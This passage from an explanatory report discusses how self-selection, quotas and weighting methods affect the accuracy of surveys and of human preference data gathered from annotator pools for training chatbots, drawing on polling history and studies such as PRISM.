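| Ages 65 and over | 1.7–2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 3.8 points | 7.2 points |
| High school education or less | 3.6 points | 6.8 points |

The opt-in samples were nearly as accurate as the panels for older people but far less accurate for young and Hispanic adults. A pool can therefore contain the right number of people under 30 and still misdescribe them. Mercer and Lau attribute much of the opt-in error to bogus respondents, who make little effort to answer truthfully and often claim to be young or Hispanic, so not all of the error is selection bias.

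The probability-based panels also had low response rates, between 1.4% and 7% when counting everyone who declined to join the panel, left it or skipped the survey. Their members were unusually engaged in civic life, and all three panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true turnout. Even so, the panels that started from a random draw had much smaller errors on most questions.

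Earlier comparisons mostly found similar results. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* (MacInnis and Krosnick, 2019) compared surveys from 2012 against 50 measures with known values. Probability samples were the most accurate, whether people answered by telephone or online. Samples that mixed random recruits with volunteers came next, and opt-in samples came last. Weighting by demographic traits did not change this order.

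### Why election polls are a special case

Opt-in polls have a better record in elections. MacInnis and Krosnick cite several studies in which opt-in polls predicted results at least as well as probability polls. But an AAPOR task force concluded in 2013 that "the evidence of their accuracy is less clear in other domains".

In Pew's study, all three opt-in samples came within 2 points, on average, of the candidates' true shares of the 2020 vote, but they overestimated the share of adults who had received food stamps in the past year by 16 points on average. Mercer and Lau had weighted every sample by party affiliation, which is closely tied to how Americans vote but much less so to whether they have a food allergy or a job.

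After each election, pollsters also learn the true result, so they can see which voters they missed and change their methods. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) shows how much they depend on this feedback. The 2024 Cooperative Election Study surveyed 60,000 adults, whom YouGov had picked from its own pool of respondents to resemble the population on traits such as gender and race. Before any weighting, its estimates of Donald Trump's vote share in each state were too low, typically by 11 to 13 points, depending on which respondents Chooi counted as voters.

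Chooi then calculated each state's effective sample size, taking bias into account. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as accurate as a random sample of 19, the 88 in Wyoming were as accurate as one of 17, and no state's effective sample size exceeded 22. The study's published weights remove most of the error, but they use the election result. Chooi also tried a correction that a pollster could have made before the vote, using the average value of ρ from the 2016 election. It cut the typical error from 13 points to 5, partly because Trump was a candidate both times and his supporters were underrepresented to a similar degree.

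There is no official count of adults who prefer cautious answers, so developers can't calculate ρ for last year's pool and apply it to this year's. YouGov's survey for the Community Alignment project may measure people's preferences accurately, but it can't be checked against an election result.

A related quantity with a known population total can sometimes help correct self-selection bias. Yang and colleagues used official vaccination counts to correct the Facebook survey's estimates of how many Americans were unwilling to be vaccinated, and the typical error fell from 13 points to 1. The test was partly circular, because the Axios-Ipsos survey supplied both the relationship used in the correction and the benchmark for judging it. To do the same for preference data, a developer would need a reliable population figure for something closely related to what people want from a chatbot.

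### Traits that could bias an annotator pool

A trait biases the results only if it is related both to joining the pool and to what people prefer. Suppose that 20% of adults use AI every day but 60% of annotators in the pool do, and that 70% of daily users prefer terse answers, compared with 45% of everyone else. Then 50% of adults prefer terse answers (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45), but 60% of the pool does (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45). The ten-point error is the 40-point gap in daily use multiplied by the 25-point gap in preferences, so it would disappear if either gap were zero.

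AI use is the most obvious candidate. People who like chatbots are probably more willing to spend an hour judging their answers, and they may have grown used to a certain style. Everyone who votes on Chatbot Arena uses chatbots. Whether this counts as bias depends on the target population. An excess of AI users matters for a claim about all adults, but much less for a claim about users of generative AI, whom Meta wanted the Community Alignment annotators to resemble. For paid platforms, a developer could measure the gap by asking annotators and a random sample of the public the same question about how often they use AI. The benchmark studies don't provide this figure, because their benchmarks cover topics such as health, work and voting.

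Time online has a clearer link to joining, since people who are rarely online are unlikely to come across an annotation platform. According to Yang and colleagues, Facebook's active users made up 87% of adults in the United States in 2021 but only 40% in India, and about three quarters of the Indian users were men. People who are online can also give different answers from people who are not. When Bradley and colleagues dropped the 21 people without home internet from one Axios-Ipsos wave of about 1,000, the estimated vaccination rate rose by half a percentage point. The difference could well be larger for opinions about chatbots, because people who are seldom online have had less chance to try one.

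People who need money should be more likely to join any platform that pays, but Pew's opt-in samples are only weak evidence that they are. Too many respondents reported receiving food stamps or unemployment benefits, and the share who reported working in the previous week was 12 points too low. False answers probably explain much of this pattern, because between 6% and 9% of respondents said they had received at least three of four government benefits in the past year, which is true of about 0.1% of American adults. Overrepresenting people who need money could bias preference data in either direction, since someone looking for work may resent AI as a competitor or value it as a help with job applications.

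The strongest evidence on who joins a pool concerns education. In the American Facebook survey, 21% of the weighted sample had no more than a high school education, compared with 39% of adults. In the Indian version, 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% in the census. These were survey respondents, not annotators, but the annotator pools also lean towards educated people. In PRISM, 59% of participants had a degree, as did many of Community Alignment's American annotators. Education could affect preferences if graduates are more comfortable with long or technical answers, though the vaccination surveys provide no evidence on that. Correcting for education may not be enough to remove the bias. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education, age, sex and ethnicity, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points.

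## What quotas guarantee and what they leave open

Recruiters often set quotas to prevent a lopsided pool. A quota is a target number of participants with a given trait, and recruiters fill it from whoever is available. It can guarantee that a pool has the right number of women under 30, for example, but not that those women have the same preferences as other women under 30. Several well-known polling failures happened because the people who filled the quotas differed from others in their groups.

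### How recruiters fill the places

In the 1940s, pollsters gave each interviewer a list of the kinds of people to find. As the American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) explained, if 53% of the population is 40 or over, 53% of the interviews should be with people of that age. Online platforms similarly open a fixed number of places for each group and close the group when its places are filled. If someone drops out, the place goes to another person who reports the same traits.

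Quotas on several traits can be separate or crossed. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 annotators from a country where half of the men and half of the women are under 45. Separate quotas require 500 men, 500 women, 500 people under 45 and 500 people aged 45 or over. A pool of 500 younger men and 500 older women would meet all four targets. Crossed quotas prevent this by requiring 250 people in each combination of age and gender.

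The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Two genders, six age bands and five ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so a sample of 300 would average five people in each. Recruiters can use fewer combinations by crossing traits only where it matters. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, describes a design from the 1960s with four groups: men under 35, men 35 and over, women with jobs and women without. It was meant to recruit enough young men and employed women, presumably because interviewers rarely found them at home.

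Sample matching takes more traits into account. For the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, Chooi explains, the researchers drew American adults from a large Census Bureau survey. For each one, they looked for the most similar person in YouGov's pool of respondents, measuring similarity by adding up the differences on traits such as gender and race. This works like a crossed quota on many traits, except that matches can be approximate. The draw determines what kind of person the study needs, but the person who answers is still a volunteer.

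Developers can also balance a pool after collecting the data by dropping people from groups that are too large, as Community Alignment did. This requires no new recruitment, but it discards data, and everyone left in the pool still chose to join.

### The assumption inside each cell

All these methods assume that within each cell, or combination of quota traits, the people who joined resemble those who didn't on whatever the researcher is measuring. A random draw makes this true on average, but in a quota sample it may be false, and researchers can't check this from the sample alone. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues argue more generally in *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence* that the design of a probability sample justifies confidence in its estimates, while conclusions from a nonprobability sample depend entirely on models.

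Suppose a developer wants to know what share of adults like a new chatbot personality. Younger and older adults each make up half of the population. 60% of the younger adults and 40% of the older adults like the personality, so 50% of all adults do. Younger adults make up 80% of the pool. In both age groups, people who like the personality are 1.5 times as likely to join the pool as people who don't.

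| Group | Share of population | Share of pool | Support in population | Support among those who joined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Younger adults | 50% | 80% | 60% | 69.2% |
| Older adults | 50% | 20% | 40% | 50.0% |

The raw pool shows 65.4% support (0.8 × 69.2 + 0.2 × 50). A quota that makes the age groups equal in size lowers the figure to 59.6%, which is closer to the truth but still almost ten points too high.

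A little algebra separates the two sources of error. For each group h, let W_h be its share of the population and w_h its share of the pool. Let p_h be the support in the population and q_h the support among those who joined. Then

error = Σ (w_h − W_h) q_h + Σ W_h (q_h − p_h).

The first sum, 5.8 points here, is the error from having the wrong mix of groups, and the second, 9.6 points, is the error from having unusual people within each group. A quota makes w_h equal to W_h, so the first sum becomes zero and the second stays the same. Taking a balanced subset does no better than a quota. If the pool has 800 younger and 200 older annotators, dropping 600 of the younger ones at random leaves a balanced set of 400, and about 60% of them will like the personality.

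Quotas can even make an estimate worse. If the pool were 80% old instead of 80% young, the raw figure would be 53.8%, because the surplus of older people would offset most of the enthusiasm of those who joined. An age quota would remove the surplus and raise the estimate to 59.6%.

### Neyman's objection and the 1948 polls

Statisticians had this argument before AI developers did. In the 1920s, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a sample of records from the 1921 Italian census before the originals were destroyed. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven traits matched the national ones. Those averages matched well, but the averages of other traits often didn't, and even for the seven traits, the spread of values matched less closely than the averages.

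Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that such a sample relies on assumptions that nobody can test without a much larger study. It might still give excellent results, but these would come from the "uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck". Part of the trouble was that Gini and Galvani chose a few very large districts, which modern quota samples don't do. But Neyman's point about assumptions also applies to quotas.

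Neyman accepted dividing a population into groups. For a survey of Polish workers, he recommended splitting the country into 113 groups of small districts and drawing districts at random from each group. This method, called stratified random sampling, controls the mix of groups much as a quota does but leaves the choice within each group to chance. According to Kalton, Neyman's paper led national statistical offices to adopt probability sampling, while market researchers and pollsters kept using quotas because they were cheaper and faster.

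The US presidential election of 1948 damaged the reputation of quotas. The three main polling organisations all used them, and all three wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. The percentages below come from Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*.

| Candidate | Crossley | Gallup | Roper | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Truman | 45 | 44 | 38 | 50 |
| Dewey | 50 | 50 | 53 | 45 |

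Gallup's interviewers could question anyone they liked as long as they filled their quotas. One explanation for the error is that Republicans were richer on average and lived in nicer neighbourhoods, which made them easier to interview. Gallup had also overestimated the Republican vote in the three previous elections, but Franklin Roosevelt won those by enough that Gallup still predicted the right winner.

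### The 2015 British polls

The best evidence on how quotas fail comes from Britain's 2015 general election. The final polls on average put the Conservatives and Labour level at 34%, but the Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. All the pollsters had used quota samples and weighted them to match population totals. In *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016) examined eight possible causes of the error and concluded that the main one was unrepresentative samples, with too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives.

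They first ruled out other explanations. A late swing to the Conservatives could explain at most about one point of the error. When pollsters questioned the same respondents again after the election, the votes they reported were no closer to the result, which counted against changed minds or failure to vote as the cause.

Two surveys that selected people at random did much better, finding Conservative leads of 6 and 7 points, close to the true figure. Their interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses, returned several times if nobody answered, and could not replace anyone who refused with someone more willing. Only about half of the selected people took part, so these surveys could have been biased too, but they measured the gap between the two main parties accurately.

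Sturgis and colleagues then used these surveys to imitate a quota sample. They kept only the people interviewers had reached on the first attempt and applied the usual demographic weights. One survey's 6-point Conservative lead became an 8-point Labour lead, and the other's 7-point Conservative lead shrank to between 1 and 3 points. The questions and interviewers were the same. People who were easy to reach were more likely to vote Labour than other people of the same age, sex and region.

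The real polls had the same problem within their cells. They underestimated the Conservative lead most clearly among people aged 45 to 64, regardless of how many people of that age they interviewed. The error was about the same for men and women, so interviewing the right number of each did not reduce it. Sturgis and colleagues wrote that the pollsters' key assumption was "strongly and consistently violated".

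Pollsters had also filled some cells with unusual people. Nearly all the polls overestimated how many people had voted in 2010, especially among the youngest adults, which suggests that the young people they reached were unusually interested in politics. But a cell can be unrepresentative in some respects without biasing the answer to a particular question. In the three polls that recorded exact ages, the group aged 65 and over had too many people under 70, too few over 74, and nobody aged 90 or older. This probably did little harm, because the Conservative lead was about the same among people in their late sixties as among those over 74.

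Sturgis and colleagues advised pollsters to look for new quota traits related both to taking part in polls and to voting. They doubted that any single trait would solve the problem, and they described a case in which none could. If Conservatives decline polls because they consider voting a private matter, the preference itself determines who takes part, and matching the sample on other traits can't fully correct for that.

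The polling company ICM added people's reported vote at the previous election to its quotas. Its final poll in 2017 gave the Conservatives a 12-point lead, but they won by 2.5 points. ICM had also moved from telephone to online polling and changed how it estimated turnout, so the new quota may not have caused the error. British polls were much more accurate in 2019. In 2024, according to the British Polling Council's *The 2024 General Election*, the final polls on average put Labour 4 points too high and the Conservatives 2.8 points too low.

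### What sample matching left behind in 2024

The American election of the same year tested sample matching. Before weighting, the matched sample typically underestimated Donald Trump's share of a state's vote by 11 to 13 points. When Chooi counted all respondents, Meng's data defect correlation for Trump averaged −0.0044 across the states, almost the same as the −0.0045 Meng found for 2016.

In a typical state, the sample had about 3 respondents for every 10,000 votes cast. With an evenly split vote, Meng's formula gives an error of 0.0044 × √(0.9997/0.0003) × 0.5, or about 13 percentage points. Matching could replace each Trump voter missing from YouGov's pool with someone who had similar recorded traits but was less likely to support Trump.

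Some of this error comes from people who didn't vote or hadn't decided. About 13% of respondents said they were unsure, wouldn't vote or would choose another candidate, and counting them lowers the shares of both main candidates. When Chooi counted only likely voters, or only people whose vote researchers later confirmed, the correlation for Trump shrank to −0.0030, but the typical error fell only slightly, to 11 or 12 points. The correlation shrank more than the error partly because it also depends on how many respondents are counted. Even when Chooi assigned every "not sure" answer to Trump, the sample underestimated his support across all states.

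These figures measure the bias that remained after matching. They don't show how much bias matching removed, since that would require the same calculation for YouGov's whole pool. Matching may have reduced the bias considerably and still left an error large enough to make the predicted winner wrong.

### How well demographics predict preferences

Balancing a pool on age, gender and ethnicity, as in PRISM's national samples and Community Alignment's subsets, changes an estimate most when these traits are closely related to what people prefer. If a pool is 60% male and men choose longer answers 5 percentage points more often than women, balancing it to 50% male changes the estimated rate of choosing longer answers by only half a percentage point.

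The evidence from other annotation tasks is mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income, education and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. It also cites research that found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education in how people rate offensiveness and politeness. The type of task may explain some of the difference between these findings. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, group traits affect judgements of hate speech and similar material but don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. Preference data can include both kinds of judgement, because people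 ask chatbots about socially charged subjects as well as less charged ones.

Studies that predict individual annotators' choices from demographics can also overstate how much demographics matter. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some earlier studies reported better predictions with demographic data but did not check whether knowing which annotator had answered would do as well. If only one annotator is a 52-year-old widowed nurse, a model given those traits may learn that person's habits and nothing about widowed nurses in general.

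A trait can explain little of the variation between individuals and still matter for a population estimate. In the chatbot personality example, support differs by 20 points between younger and older adults. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer with an even split is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance between the age groups is 0.1² = 0.01, so age explains only 4% of the variation. A quota on age is still worth having because it removes 5.8 points of error, but it has no effect on the other 96% of the variation, which lies within the age groups.

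*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how different groups rank AI models, and its results suggest that age is the most important of the three traits. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Developers who balance their pools on ethnicity but not on politics are therefore leaving out a trait that mattered at least as much in this study. Ranks are a rough measure, though, because very small differences in score can change the order of models.

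Three analyses of the PRISM data show that the answer also depends on what researchers measure:

- *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* itself looked at what people talk about. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the links between identity and topic were statistically significant, at a threshold that chance alone would pass about 1% of the time. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example.
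- *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that participants under 45 gave lower ratings than older ones to responses that were toxic or told personal stories.
- *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally prefer responses that sound less human, and that this preference didn't differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

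Balancing a pool on age could therefore correct an estimate of how much the public dislikes toxic responses but do little for an estimate of how human people want a chatbot to sound. An imbalance in age, gender or race may not bias the second estimate much either. Any large bias would then have to come from something else that affects both who joins and what they prefer.

Religion is a plausible example. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. In the YouGov survey for the Community Alignment project, people within each of the five countries differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular responses. Suppose half of a country's adults are religious, and 60% of religious adults prefer the faith-based reply, compared with 20% of other adults. Then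 40% of all adults prefer it. In a pool that is 30% religious, the figure would be 32%, even if the pool matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

Recruiting more people under the same quotas wouldn't close that gap. The PRISM researchers ordered at least 300 places per country because 300 was the minimum for what they called a "statistical guarantee of representativeness", which at best covers age, gender and ethnicity.

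### Why quotas are still useful

Quotas save money and time because, as Kalton notes, researchers who use them don't need to list every household or keep trying to reach people who are hard to find. For a developer who already recruits through an online platform, setting a quota may take little more than choosing an option on a form. Adding quotas will usually reduce the error compared with using the same platform without them, as it did in the example with the pool that was 80% young.

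Quotas also ensure that small groups are present. A random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A quota of two places rules this out. Two people can't tell a developer much about their group, but a larger quota can supply enough people to study the group separately.

PRISM tested how the makeup of a panel affects which model it chooses for the wider sample. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of white people chose models that did slightly better on average across the whole sample but worse among participants who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the worse results for those participants.

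Quotas are most useful on traits that affect whether people join, like the 1960s design's quotas for young men and employed women. An annotator pool could reserve places for people who rarely use AI or have little formal education. These quotas would be harder to fill than gender quotas, and the first would also need a reliable estimate of how many adults rarely use AI.

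## What weighting can repair

A quota corrects the mix of annotators before a developer collects the data. Weighting corrects it afterwards by counting some annotators more than others. It discards nobody, but it requires a dataset that records who the annotators are. PRISM is unusual among public preference datasets in recording this.

### Four methods

Post-stratification divides the annotators into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree. Each annotator's weight is their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the earlier example of a chatbot personality, younger adults were half of the population but 80% of the pool, so each younger annotator gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted estimate is 59.6%, the same as with an age quota, and the true figure is still 50%. Like a quota, post-stratification assumes that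 the people in a cell who joined the pool resemble those who didn't.

It also needs the population share of every cell, and at least one annotator in each. Raking needs only the totals for each trait. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, describe raking as the standard method of the Pew Research Center and many other pollsters. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the totals for the first trait, then the second, which usually disturbs the first, and repeats until all the totals match. Suppose half of a population is male and 40% of its adults have degrees. Raking would change a pool of 1,000 annotators as follows.

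| Step | Men, degree | Men, no degree | Women, degree | Women, no degree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original pool | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| After matching gender | 333 | 167 | 250 | 250 |
| After matching education | 229 | 240 | 171 | 360 |
| After repeating both until they settle | 241 | 259 | 159 | 341 |

Raking multiplies the weights of everyone in a group by the same factor, so it preserves the link between traits in the pool. In this pool, men's odds of having a degree are twice women's, and they are still twice as high after raking, as the last row shows. If men and women in the population are equally likely to have degrees, men with degrees should make up 20% of the total, but raking puts them at 24%. An analyst who knows the population shares for pairs of traits can rake on the pairs too.

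Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person was to join the annotator pool. It needs a reference sample, usually from a high-quality survey that recorded the same traits. The analyst merges the two samples and fits a model that predicts which one each person came from. An annotator's weight is the predicted probability of belonging to the reference sample divided by the probability of belonging to the pool. An annotator whose traits give them an 80% chance of coming from the pool gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 4. The method can handle many traits at once, but it depends on the model, the quality of the reference sample, and the traits having been measured the same way in both samples.

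Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) models people's answers instead of their decision to join. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the answer from a person's traits, uses it to predict the average answer ŷ_j in each cell j, and averages the predictions using the number of people N_j that each cell has in the population:

estimate = Σ N_j ŷ_j / Σ N_j.

The multilevel part deals with sparse cells. If a cell contains only two annotators, the model relies mostly on data from other people of the same age, education and so on. This lets MRP use thousands of cells, but it assumes that traits predict answers the same way among people who joined as in the population. MRP also needs a new model for every question, and it produces a population estimate rather than a weight for each annotator.

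### What all four assume

Kawano and colleagues show that the methods address the same bias. If π is a person's chance of joining, w the weight they would get and y their answer, the bias of a weighted average is the covariance of πw and y across the population. Propensity weighting is meant to remove this bias by making πw the same for everyone. MRP instead relies on predicting y so well that the remaining error is unrelated to joining. Doubly robust estimators combine both approaches, and with enough data they are right if either model is right.

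These methods work only if the dataset records the traits that influence both joining and preferences, and researchers know how common those traits are in the population. A census counts people by age and education but not by how often they use AI. Every kind of person also needs some chance of joining, because weighting only changes how much each participant counts. PRISM accepted only fluent English speakers, so no weights could make its 12 participants in France represent French adults who speak no English. MRP would still produce an estimate for those adults by extrapolating from the participants, but the data couldn't show whether it was right.

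An election poll discussed in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about people who didn't respond. In the poll, from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the rest, the poll shows only that support was between 0.7% and 99.4%.

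### The price of large weights

Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because they come to depend heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with a design effect. For n annotators with weights w, it is

n × Σw² / (Σw)².

It equals 1 when all the weights are the same and rises as they spread out.

Suppose people over 65 are 5% of a pool of 1,000 annotators but 22% of the population. Each of the 50 older annotators gets a weight of 0.22/0.05 = 4.4, and each of the other 950 gets 0.78/0.95, or about 0.82. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,608, so by Kish's formula the design effect is about 1.6 and the effective sample size is about 620. This effective sample size reflects only variance, while Meng's version also includes bias. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. When they are closely related, weighting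 can reduce the variance.

The formula does not show whether those 50 people are typical of their age group. People over 65 who sign up for online tasks may well be unusually keen on technology. *A critical review of studies investigating the quality of data* (Callegaro, Villar and colleagues, 2014) describes a comparison of 19 Dutch opt-in panels in which 81% of respondents of all ages went online daily, compared with 68% of the public.

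Suppose 60% of people under 65 want a feature that lets a chatbot act without asking permission first, but only 40% of people over 65 do. Older people make up 22% of the public, so 55.6% of the public wants the feature. In a pool of 1,000 annotators, only 50 are over 65. The younger annotators are typical of their age group, but 60% of the older ones want the feature, which is 20 points above their age group. The estimate is therefore 60% with or without weighting. Weighting removes 3.4 points of error that came from having too few older people, but it adds 3.4 points because the older annotators' 20-point difference now applies to 22% of the estimate instead of 5%. It also raises the standard error from 1.5 to 2.0 points. If 70% of the older annotators had wanted the feature, weighting would have made the estimate worse, moving it from 60.5% to 62.2%.

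### Pew's test of weighting methods

How often weighting helps depends on the pool and the question. In June and July 2016, three opt-in suppliers each surveyed more than 10,000 American adults for Pew. Mercer and colleagues compared the answers with 24 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. They drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted each one in 14 ways, repeating this 1,000 times. They used seven methods (raking, propensity weighting, matching and four combinations of them), each with two sets of traits. The smaller set was age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. The larger set added party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

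Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. Raking on demographics reduced it to 7.7 points, and adding the political traits reduced it by another 1.4, to 6.3. More elaborate methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The best result from any method was 6.0 points, so weighting removed at most about 30% of the error. Weighting on demographics probably did so little partly because the suppliers had already filled quotas for the same demographics.

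Sample size hardly mattered either. Raking on the larger set of variables left an average error of 6.3 points whether the sample had 2,000 people or 8,000. The test did not include MRP.

The political traits helped most with questions related to politics and made little difference to questions about family life. Errors on political engagement averaged 22.3 points before weighting, and adding the political traits cut them to 10.6. Weighted samples still overstated turnout in the 2014 midterm elections by 17 points, although some respondents may have falsely said they voted.

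Weighting made the errors on personal finances larger. The respondents were more educated than the public but also worse off. They were less likely to work full-time, and the share who said someone in their household had received food stamps was 13 points too high. Weighting reduced the influence of highly educated respondents, who tend to have more money, so the weighted sample looked even poorer. A developer who weights annotators by education could run into the same problem. If a platform attracts graduates who are short of work, giving more weight to annotators without degrees would correct the education figures but could make the pool even less typical in its attitudes to automation.

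No census records party or ideology, so Mercer and colleagues built their own population data. They took a large Census Bureau survey and used a statistical model to add the missing traits from other surveys. Developers could do the same for AI use or religion if a good random survey had asked about them.

### A simulation with a hidden cause

Pew could measure how much error remained but not exactly what caused it. Kawano and colleagues controlled the cause by simulating it. They treated census survey records for about 1.5 million Californians as a complete population and drew artificial opt-in samples of about 74,000 people, in which the chance of joining depended mainly on income relative to the poverty line. From these samples, they tried to estimate the share of people with public health coverage in each of 281 areas. The estimators could use age, ethnicity and sex but not income.

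The simulation had three levels of bias, chosen to match the range of errors in Pew's later comparison of six samples. The table gives results for two methods that used only the opt-in sample and population counts. The typical errors are root mean squared errors across the areas.

| Level of bias | Raw error | Typical error, weighted | Typical error, MRP | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
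| Favourable | 3.0 points | 4.1 points | 3.5 points | 86% weighted, 77% MRP |
| Typical | 6.1 points | 6.1 points | 5.5 points | 61% weighted, 32% MRP |
| Extreme | 19.0 points | 18.3 points | 17.5 points | 3% weighted, almost none for MRP |

The raw error is for the whole state and the others are for small areas, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But when income drove the bias, adjusting for age, ethnicity and sex clearly left most of it in place. The confidence intervals were also far too narrow, and MRP's were the worst because its estimates were more precise but centered on the wrong values. Kawano and colleagues compared several ways of computing propensity weights from the same traits and got nearly identical results.

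At the typical level of bias, estimates from the 74,000 volunteers were about as accurate as those from a model fitted to a random sample of about 7,000. The most accurate methods also used a random sample in which people had answered the question itself, which developers rarely have.

### Why the Xbox polls worked

The best-known success for weighting came from a very lopsided sample. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used a poll of Xbox games console users taken during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Of the 345,858 participants, 93% were men and 65% were under 30. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

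Wang and colleagues then applied MRP. They combined sex, ethnicity, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the previous election into 176,256 cells, or about one for every two participants. They took the population counts from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. On the day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result, and their state estimates were off by 2.5 points on average. Few women aged 65 and over play on an Xbox, but the estimate of Obama's support among them was 49.5%, close to the 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

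Three of the eight traits were political, and these strongly predict how people vote. If someone is a conservative Republican who voted for John McCain in 2008, an interest in video games adds little to the prediction. Using the same polls, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in support during the 2012 campaign came from changes in which party's supporters answered polls, and that few voters changed their minds.

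MRP did far worse without those traits in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (Metrick and Wang, 2026). Metrick and Wang applied it to Cooperative Election Study respondents whose turnout they could confirm from voter records, 26,951 in 2020 and 22,061 in 2024. Their model included each person's age, gender, ethnicity and education, and how their state and district had voted in the previous election, but not the person's own party or past vote. In both years it underestimated the Republican vote share in congressional districts by 16 to 18 points on average. In the 2020 sample, the odds of a voter being Republican rather than Democratic were about 0.6 times what they should have been, and Republicans were underrepresented even among people of the same age, gender, ethnicity and education.

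Metrick and Wang corrected the 2024 estimates with an adjustment they had fitted to the 2020 results. The adjusted 95% intervals contained the true result in 98.2% of districts. Like Chooi's correction, this one relies on an earlier election to measure the size of the bias.

The Xbox study was also controversial among statisticians. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) discusses the objection that opt-in polling has no theoretical foundation and that its standard errors therefore have no clear meaning. It adds that random sampling is more transparent, because outsiders can see how researchers chose the sample.

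Preference data is closer to Metrick and Wang's case than to the Xbox polls. Developers usually know their annotators' age, gender and education, but they have no equivalent of a past vote.

### Weights in model training

Pollsters use weights to estimate a percentage, but developers can also use them in training. A reward model learns by minimising its loss, which for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. To weight the data, developers multiply each annotator's loss by their weight. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses the formula

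L = Σ w_i L_i / Σ w_i,

where L_i is annotator i's average loss over all their comparisons. Averaging within each person first keeps prolific annotators from dominating, which would matter for a dataset like HH. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a similar formula for a different purpose, giving less weight to inconsistent answers.

Suppose that every annotator in the earlier pool with 50 people over 65 is typical of their age group. 60% of the younger annotators prefer response A to response B, but only 10% of the older ones do. Without weights, 57.5% of annotators choose A, and the best-fitting score gap is 0.30 in A's favour. With weights, A's share falls to 49% and the gap becomes 0.04 in B's favour, so training encourages B instead of A.

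*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tested weighted training on PRISM. Its weights came from a lottery over possible 145-person panels, each matching US adults on seven traits, including religion and education. Each participant's weight was their chance of being on the panel drawn. The researchers trained one language model on all the data without weights, one on all the data with weights, and one on a single panel's data. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against the constitution Anthropic had based on its public consultation.

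The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The model trained on the single panel beat the unweighted one in 62%. Better representation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the weighted loss is the average of the losses from all possible panels. The panel may have been a lucky draw. Its model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times on average, compared with twice for the others, although the ranking stayed the same when the researchers trained it less. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and an AI judge is a weak substitute for asking Americans which model they prefer. The experiment shows that weights can change a model's behaviour slightly, but it is poor evidence that they bring a model closer to the American public.

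Developers can get a similar effect by copying annotations instead of changing the loss. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, call this population-aligned instance replication. Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, but a tweet was labelled by six type A annotators and three type B. Post-stratification gives type A a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and type B a weight of 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the developer copies each type B annotation once. The tweet then has 12 annotations, six of each type. The copies add no new opinions, so they don't raise the sample size to 12. By Kish's formula, the nine weighted annotators are worth about eight equally weighted ones.

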